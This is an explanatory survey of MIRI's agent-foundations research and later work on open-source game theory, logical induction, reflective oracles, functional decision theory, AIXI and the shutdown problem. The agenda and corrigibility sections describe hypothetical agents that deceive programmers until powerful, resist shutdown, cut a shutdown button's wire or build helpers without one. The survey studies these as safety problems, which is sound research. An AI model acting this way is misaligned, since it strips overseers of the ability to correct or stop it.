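The Löbian obstacle may matter less for agents that use probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility tile. The obstacle remains a problem for logical models of agents. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. The paper presents two logics that avoid this.

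### The problems in the 2014 agenda

By the end of 2014 MIRI had placed the Löbian obstacle in a wider programme. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described six topics, and MIRI prepared a supporting paper on each. Four belong to highly reliable agent design. The other two are how to make an agent safe when its designers have made mistakes and how to give it good goals.

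MIRI looked for such problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were much simpler. Soares explained this test in his 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. His example is a program that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter and has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. That much computing power would make some AI tasks easy. If an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers, a program can treat every possible computer program up to some length as a theory of how the box works. It discards the theories that conflict with the box's past behavior and gives the answers that the remaining ones predict will score best. But nothing scores the diamond program on how much diamond it makes. It would have to find the carbon atoms within its theories, and it has access only to the sensor readings they predict. So nobody would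 know how to write the diamond program, even for this computer.

The agenda's first topic, realistic world-models, includes the problem of giving an agent a goal stated in terms of atoms, such as making diamond. The agent has to find the atoms in its model of the world, which is especially hard if it later replaces that model with one based on quantum physics. An agent that instead judged its success by its observations might take control of its own sensors and make no diamond. Punishing it for trying to control its sensors would give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it was powerful enough to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a version of Solomonoff induction for an agent inside the world it is learning about.

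In decision theory, the first technical agenda's goal was a procedure that always finds the best action available to a given agent in a given environment. Which action is best depends on what would happen under the actions the agent does not take. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defecting, so both copies defect. But the copies are certain to make the same move, and a good theory should take this into account. It is much less clear what the theory should recommend when the other program is written in a different language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

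An agent can also be uncertain about things that follow logically from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes people know all the consequences of their beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should give to logical statements before it has worked out whether they are true. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that year that no computer could even approximate it. Without a good theory of this kind of uncertainty, people could not tell when a powerful system's estimates of a plan's effects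 were unreliable.

Vingean reflection, the agenda's name for the wider problem behind the Löbian obstacle, is the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter one without predicting everything it will do. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general. Engineers can check that a drone obeys certain rules, but a general must run a whole war and will come up with strategies that nobody expected. If an AI becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, a mistake in how it judges those modifications could make the final system dangerous even if the original was safe.

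The section on error tolerance deals with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. Its simplest problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button or to stop others from pressing it. An agent with a faulty goal might otherwise resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal after a shutdown. An agent penalised for deception could still look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition of deception. Specifying that an agent should have little effect on the world is also hard, since even its own memory chips are part of the world.

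Value specification is about how an agent could learn what people want. One precise question is how the agent can detect ambiguities in its training data, so that it can ask for clarification. Suppose the data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits the data might be that human-shaped things should look happy, and the agent might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. Even an agent that understood what its designers meant might not act on it, just as people understand that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it led to reproduction, but still use contraceptives.

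### The case for the agenda and the replies to it

Soares, Fallenstein and their colleagues made six main claims in support of this programme, and each met with objections:

1. *Tests alone cannot show that a smarter-than-human system is safe.* Steinhardt thought statistical guarantees might be enough, and pointed out that brains keep working after losing a part. Yudkowsky replied in the conversation MIRI published that statistics work when the cases are all alike, as with 1,000 draws from the same barrel. An AI that has behaved well in 10,000 simulations faces something new when it acts in the world, and unlike a brain it could edit its own code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains a different objection. An agent has to assume some probabilities before it can prove anything about its environment, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistics. This is a good argument against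 relying on proofs about the outside world. It has less force against Yudkowsky's proposal, which was mainly about proofs that concern code on a chip.

2. *Designers have to build in safety from the start.* Steinhardt thought that with enough technical work they could add it later. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build with opaque statistical methods. Would it be unsafe to use it in a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky was happy to include it if people understood the learning algorithm, even if they didn't understand everything it had learned. He was worried about the parts that control self-modification, and doubted that anyone could fit a safe overall design onto a finished system.

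3. *If nobody could solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, people are missing some basic concepts.* An obvious objection is that real computers have limits, so a solution that ignores them may be useless. Yudkowsky answered with the same comparison to computer chess that the agenda uses, but admitted that he could not be certain self-modifying AI was similar. Soares conceded that researchers could probably have got far with neural networks without probability theory, but thought they would have found it harder to make them reliable.

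4. *The missing concepts will be useful whatever the first such systems look like.* A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that one could equally well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, and that MIRI's model might be one of ten billion equally likely ones. It would be better to wait until the design of AGI was clearer. Yudkowsky replied that a first model is worth having even if it is wrong, because people can then say exactly what it lacks. Soares gave the example of probability theory, which helps with any program that handles uncertainty. These replies give reasons to hope that the work would carry over to other designs, but they don't show that it was likely to. Muehlhauser himself thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is much closer to what companies have since built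 than to the agents in MIRI's models.

5. *Neither ordinary AI research nor AI systems themselves can be relied on to solve these problems in time.* Another commenter, in the LessWrong thread on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, expected researchers to solve most of them on the way to any advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein doubted this, since flawed methods such as causal reasoning might be good enough to build a superintelligence. They accepted that their work could also help people build more capable systems, but expected it to help more with alignment. They also considered the idea of building an AI that makes fairly good decisions, using it only where people trust it, and asking it for a better theory. They replied that people did not yet know enough to be confident even in this plan. Before anyone had developed probability theory, it would have been hard even to explain to a machine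 what a good way of revising probabilities was.

6. *It is better to start now.* The work might turn out to be irrelevant, as Soares and Fallenstein admitted. They thought it would be worse to need a theory of corrigibility in a few decades and find that nobody had made any progress. This is a reason to start early on something, though not necessarily on these six topics. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein were more worried that society would accept unsafe ones.

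## The main technical results and how later work has used them

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators published partial answers to several of the agenda's questions. Mathematicians and computer scientists still build on the results about cooperating programs, uncertainty about mathematics and agents that model each other. Functional decision theory has led to more philosophical argument than new theorems. The paper on corrigibility did not solve its main problem, which people well beyond MIRI have since worked on.

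### Programs that cooperate by proof

The agenda used two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma to show where causal reasoning fails. Participants at MIRI's April 2013 workshop studied a harder case, in which the programs may differ but each can read the other's source code before playing a single round. With typical payoffs, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

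In the 1980s, game theorists had found one way for such programs to cooperate. A program now known as CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither programmer can do better by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two programs that simply simulate each other never finish.

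In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for the other to make the first move, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. In fact both FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. Let A be the statement that the first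 FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. The proof has four steps:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part. So if "A and B" is provable, both FairBots cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, because the reasoning only concerns how two programs work. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
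4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B". Both FairBots find what they are looking for and cooperate.

In symbols, the first line below leads to the second, and Löb's theorem does the rest:

$$(\Box A \to B) \land (\Box B \to A)$$

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

Löb's theorem lets these two programs cooperate, and it also underlies the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs. The programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different formal systems.

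FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste. They compared CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, and pointed out that nobody would repay the virus by infecting their friends. Their next program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It has to look for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists.

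| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and it is hard even to say what the best program would be. For any two programs of this type that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues warned that their setting is artificial, because it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They thought they had shown that a better approach to decision theory was possible, but not that it was practical.

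One obvious difficulty is that FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. Critch gave it a limit. His FairBot<sub>k</sub> considers only proofs of fewer than *k* characters and defects if it finds none. The original argument no longer works, because a short proof may exist while the proof that it exists is too long. So he proved a version of Löb's theorem for statements *p(k)* that depend on a number. With a subscript on □ for the maximum length of the proof, and a function *f* that grows fast enough, it is roughly

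$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k)$$

Two such FairBots therefore cooperate once their limits are large enough, as do many other pairs of programs that respond to proofs of cooperation in the same way. The theorem doesn't specify how large the limits must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest limits that work.

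This line of research is now called open-source game theory, and most of its recent authors have no connection with MIRI. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, applied it to institutions that can read each other's rules, and listed ten open problems. One concerned a match between FairBot<sub>k</sub>, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

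Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved this problem for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof about them into an equally long proof with the actions swapped. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The same symmetry shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, although CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot.

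Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. They could not settle every match, because sometimes one program has to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough to fit within the search limit. They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. For the unsettled matches, they had to assume an outcome. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation under one assumption, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

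Other researchers have kept the setting and replaced the proofs. Levine describes programs that simulate their opponents but occasionally act without simulating them, so the simulations end. Supporters of this method find it more robust and easier to understand than Löb's theorem. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports experiments in which language models write programs and read their opponents' programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot derivation, then uses language models to interpret other agents' strategies approximately. This approach is much closer to practical use, but an approximate interpretation doesn't give FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

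### Logical induction

One question in the agenda was what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should give to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, answered with an imaginary stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, and a slow process of deduction proves more theorems.

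A trader is a program that selects what to buy and sell each day to profit from bad prices. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the day number. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner whose prices satisfy this criterion is called a logical inductor.

To make this precise, one has to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true. Let $D_n$ be the theorems published by day *n*, and let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day *i*, including the cash paid or received. Let *W* be any way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with $D_n$ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The possible values of everything the trader holds, over all days and all such labellings, form the set

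$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \geq 1,\; W \text{ agrees with } D_n\,\}$$

A trader exploits the market if the set of its possible net worths over time has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the theorem is proved on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has risked about $50 by then, and gains 50 cents on each later purchase, so these prices fail the logical induction criterion. Traders can also make money without knowing what a statement means. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is sure to get a dollar back.

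The digits of π show what the criterion requires when no proof is within reach. Consider the statements "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for ever larger *n*, and suppose the reasoner must price each one long before anyone can calculate the digit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares while limiting how many were unsettled at once. The trader would owe a dollar on about one share in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

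A logical inductor's prices must come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can find. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. The inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs for each new input, perhaps long before the program finishes running on it. The researchers compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

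Statements about the prices themselves could cause a paradox. One example is "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. If traders switched abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires that a small change in price produces only a small change in what a trader buys or sells. This ensures that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither.

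Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain only a tiny amount. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

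Many properties of logical inductors follow from the single criterion. Their prices settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, also mentions that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that rely on proof from having comparable trust in theirs.

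The algorithm is not practical, because it works through every possible efficient trader by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate, for every statement and every level of confidence, a deadline by which the price must have passed that level for good if the statement is provable. It could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. The price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1, so it would eventually miss one. No program can decide provability for every statement, so no program can calculate the deadlines. A logical inductor also cannot focus on the one question that matters for a decision.

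Later theorists have treated logical induction as the standard result on its subject. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature and uses it as a starting point for bets on claims that nobody can settle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead aims to estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments about it. A logical inductor gives weight to whichever methods have done well so far, while a heuristic estimator is supposed to follow the reasoning in an argument. Levine suggests using logical induction in open-source games, so that a program can have some confidence in its opponent before finding a proof. All of these uses are theoretical, though Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped that a simplified market with a few fast traders might work well in practice, as simplified versions of Solomonoff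 induction do.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A logical inductor predicts mathematics, but an agent in the world also has to predict other agents that are predicting it. AIXI, the idealised learner, cannot do this properly because its hypotheses are the environments that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI itself, so those hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Game theory usually avoids the problem by listing the players separately from everything else.

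Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted players to be ordinary parts of the environment. They imagined an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Such an oracle seems impossible at first, because a program could query it about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong.

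A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. At that borderline, neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents with such an oracle can use ordinary causal decision theory in an environment that contains other agents like themselves.

This made progress possible on an older question in game theory. A player who uses Bayes' rule can learn how an opponent behaves only if the player gave that behaviour some probability at the start, a condition game theorists call having a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet for all the players at once. If they consider only simple strategies, the best response to their beliefs may be a complicated strategy that none of them considered. Adding that strategy changes everyone's beliefs, and the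 best response to the new beliefs may again be missing.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to close this gap in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. An agent that plans optimally for a mixture of these environments can itself be simulated this way, so the class includes environments that contain other such agents, and each agent gives the others some probability from the start. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, although it cannot determine when they have settled.

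Cole Wyeth and his co-authors, who include Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They report that the 2016 paper did not state or prove its result quite correctly. They construct a suitable class of strategies and show that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Before that, the players can take advantage of what they have observed. Against someone who usually plays rock in rock, paper, scissors, a Bayesian player might well choose paper, whereas classical theory recommends playing at random. The result depends on all the players consulting the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and his co-authors find hard to justify.

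*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world. The approach's most serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

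Researchers have since applied the method to agents that predict their own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own strategy as well as its environment. Such an agent also needs a grain of truth about itself, because it can't learn its own strategy unless that strategy is among its hypotheses. The paper shows that reflective oracles solve this problem, as does a variant it introduces, the reflective universal inductor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues the work on prediction. A small group of theorists now uses reflective oracles, a decade after MIRI's researchers introduced them.

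### Functional decision theory

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* use causal decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought was wrong. Their *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) developed the earlier timeless and updateless theories into one rule: an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that agents who follow this rule get more than causal agents in Newcomb's problem, and more than evidential agents in the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as the chewing gum case. They argued that these agents also do better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift to a traveller stranded in a desert if the traveller will pay $1,000 in town. Once in town, a causal or evidential agent has nothing to gain by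 paying, because the rescue has already happened. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. A functional agent would pay, so the driver gives it the lift.

Critics have looked for cases where the rule leads to disaster, and the philosopher William MacAskill gave one in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it holds a bomb if a predictor expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and has left a note saying it put a bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though the agent can see that this will kill it.

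Defenders reply that an agent with this disposition almost never faces a bomb. Someone who always takes the right box is certain to pay $100, while someone who always takes the left box has a one in 10²⁴ chance of dying. Before the prediction, the left box is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill's point was that the agent now knows the unlikely mistake has happened and has to decide what to do given that knowledge. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a rational choice is the best act in the situation at hand or the act that the best policy would require.

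Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, questioned whether agents who follow functional decision theory do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he described a man who would be miserable if he had children, and whose father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Under that theory, which treats both decisions as one, the man should have children, since otherwise he would probably never have been born. Men who follow causal decision theory don't have children in this situation and lead happier lives.

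A more technical objection is that nobody has said exactly when two physical processes compute the same function. MacAskill's example was a pair of calculators that work the same way inside but use opposite symbols for plus and minus. Whether they run the same function seems to depend on how people read the display. Like timeless decision theory, the theory lacks a general account of what would follow if a computation gave a different output. Garrabrant and colleagues considered whether logical induction could help with such questions. Before a false statement is refuted, a logical inductor probably assigns reasonable probabilities to what would follow from it. But the probability of the statement itself eventually falls to zero, so the researchers could not guarantee sensible answers.

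Functional decision theory has some published support. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Topper simulated functional agents competing directly with causal and evidential ones in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), and reported that the functional agents did well. Such a simulation cannot settle the philosophical question of which theory is right, because the winner depends on how often the agents meet copies or good predictors of themselves.

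Open-source games are the clearest example of such meetings. Barasz and colleagues noted that reading an opponent's source code is much like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Critch concluded that causal decision theory is not adequate for programs that read each other, because a program in these games benefits from its decision before making it. But FairBot and its relatives follow rules their programmers wrote for one game. They don't calculate what functional decision theory recommends, and the theory still lacks a general procedure for this.

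### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The agenda's simplest question about error tolerance was how to give an agent preferences that let people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, broadly describes a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction, does not deceive its operators, and repairs safety measures that break. The paper then studies a much narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button.

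The agent has a normal utility function for its work and a second one that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one utility function with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. It makes sure that any new agents it builds also obey the button.
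5. Otherwise it does its normal work.

The second and third properties pull in opposite directions. If shutting down is worth less to the agent than working, the agent has a reason to protect itself from the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to press the button. Armstrong had suggested a way to balance the two, called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus that exactly makes up for what it loses. With $U_N$ for the normal utility and $U_S$ for the shutdown utility, the agent's utility after a press is

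$$U_S + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility from its work and none from shutting down. If someone presses its shutdown button, it gets a bonus of 100 units. Both outcomes are then worth 100 to the agent, so it won't give up even one unit to prevent the press or to cause it.

Such an agent also won't spend one unit on keeping the button working. It will cut the wire to the button if the wire is in its way, and it will build a helper without a shutdown button if doing so takes slightly fewer resources. Soares and his co-authors proved that the designs they considered lack the fourth property, as Koen Holtman recounts in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). They concluded that the problem was wide open.

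The timing of the bonus matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the bonus equals the value the agent would expect from continuing, once it has reached the point where someone may press the button. If the route to that point is worth 6 to the agent and a route around it is worth 10, the agent still takes the route around it. The paper proposes basing the bonus instead on what the agent would get if it avoided shutdown altogether.

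*Human Control* (2023) identifies conditions under which utility indifference succeeds. The agent must believe that humans could give any instruction, and it must lose nothing by being cautious. The people in charge must be watchful and still able to shut down the agent and anything it has built. These conditions are demanding, and the last one assumes much of what designers wanted the utility function to provide.

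*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes several other approaches researchers had tried. One is to build agents that act as if nobody will ever interrupt them. Some ordinary learning algorithms already do this, because they choose each action assuming they will act optimally from then on. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used a form of indifference to modify common learning algorithms so that they don't learn to prevent interruptions. Other researchers argued that a shutdown button is of little use if people notice misbehaviour too late, and proposed testing the agent continuously.

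Philosophers have also worked on the problem and changed its requirements. Elliott Thornley dropped the wider parts of corrigibility and kept the requirements that the agent shut down on command and neither prevent nor cause the command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the ban on causing the command, because people might want an agent to ask for its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It lets the right behaviour depend on the circumstances and replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down.

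AI companies have adopted the broader idea of corrigibility. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight, including by resisting shutdown or retraining, though they may object openly. This is close to what Soares and his co-authors meant by corrigibility in 2015. Anthropic relies on training to produce this behaviour, whereas Soares and his co-authors were looking for a utility function that would provably produce it.

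## Other formal theories of agents developed in the same years

Researchers outside MIRI also looked for a mathematical theory of agents. Hutter's AIXI, bounded optimality from computer science, and program equilibrium from game theory are all older than the 2014 agenda. Causal models of incentives came a few years after it. These theories start from different assumptions, so researchers can use them to study different problems.

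| Theory | Question | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality (1995) | Which program does best on a particular machine? | The machine, the goal and the likely environments |
| AIXI (2000) | What would an ideal learner do in an unknown world? | A reward signal, unlimited computing power and an agent outside its environment |
| Program equilibrium (2004) | What can players achieve if their programs read each other? | A known game and a reliable exchange of source code |
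| MIRI's agenda (2014) | How could an agent inside the world reason and decide reliably? | Little about the agent's design; its place in the world is an open problem |
| Causal incentive models (2019) | What does a system have reason to observe or influence? | A known diagram of causes and effects |

### AIXI and the Solomonoff prior

An agent can maximise expected utility only if it knows how likely each outcome is, which it doesn't know in an unfamiliar world. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gave a theoretical solution to this problem by combining decision theory with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964. Hutter developed the theory further in a 2005 book.

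Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. These starting weights are the Solomonoff prior. The method discards programs that conflict with the data and predicts with the rest. After the digits 0101010101, a short program that keeps printing "01" outweighs longer ones that print the same ten digits and then something else.

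AIXI extends this to an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definition in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_n}\sum_{e_n}R(h)\,w(h), \qquad w(h)=\sum_{q\text{ produces }h}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action at the present step *t*, *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the observation and reward that follow it, and *n* is the last step. The letter *h* stands for a complete history of actions, observations and rewards, and *R*(*h*) is the reward in it from step *t* onward. The weight *w*(*h*) is the sum of the starting weights of all programs *q* that would produce this history. The alternating maximums and sums describe planning, in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over what might happen next, chooses the best action after that,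 and so on to the last step.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In the 12-bit program, pressing the right button gives a reward of 3 and pressing the left button gives 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 80%. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left.

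*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may well do better in any particular environment. Hutter also proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though not always of those it avoids. He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the weighted average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI by definition gets the top score.

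Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can tell in general whether another program will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each one *t* steps of computation. Since there are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> such programs, a 100-bit limit means considering more than 10<sup>30</sup> programs for every action. A much rougher approximation runs on ordinary computers and learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance.

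### The anvil problem

Every program that AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as input and produces its observations and rewards as output. None of them describes where the actions come from. AIXI can therefore predict that its camera will go dark if an anvil falls on it, but it cannot represent the possibility that the anvil will destroy whatever chooses its actions. This makes AIXI a dualistic agent. More data would not help, because none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself.

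*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is a dialogue about this difficulty. One character proposes training AIXI to fear damage by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil over its head. This might well work for dangers the trainers foresee. But AIXI would still be confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memory, so it would have no reason to avoid a danger it hadn't been trained to fear.

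One reader replied that this kind of mistake would have killed or maimed his own children if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually acquire one. Another reader imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places, where it could learn that when someone destroys one, it can no longer see or act there. That seems right, but it only shows that AIXI can learn to value a machine when it has others, since it has no experience of losing the last one.

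A program in AIXI's hypotheses can also stop producing observations, and some researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this interpretation in a version of AIXI that allows a wider choice of utility functions. Bensinger had earlier objected that a halting program represents the end of everything, whereas a useful agent needs to represent a world that continues after its death.

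### Putting the agent inside its environment

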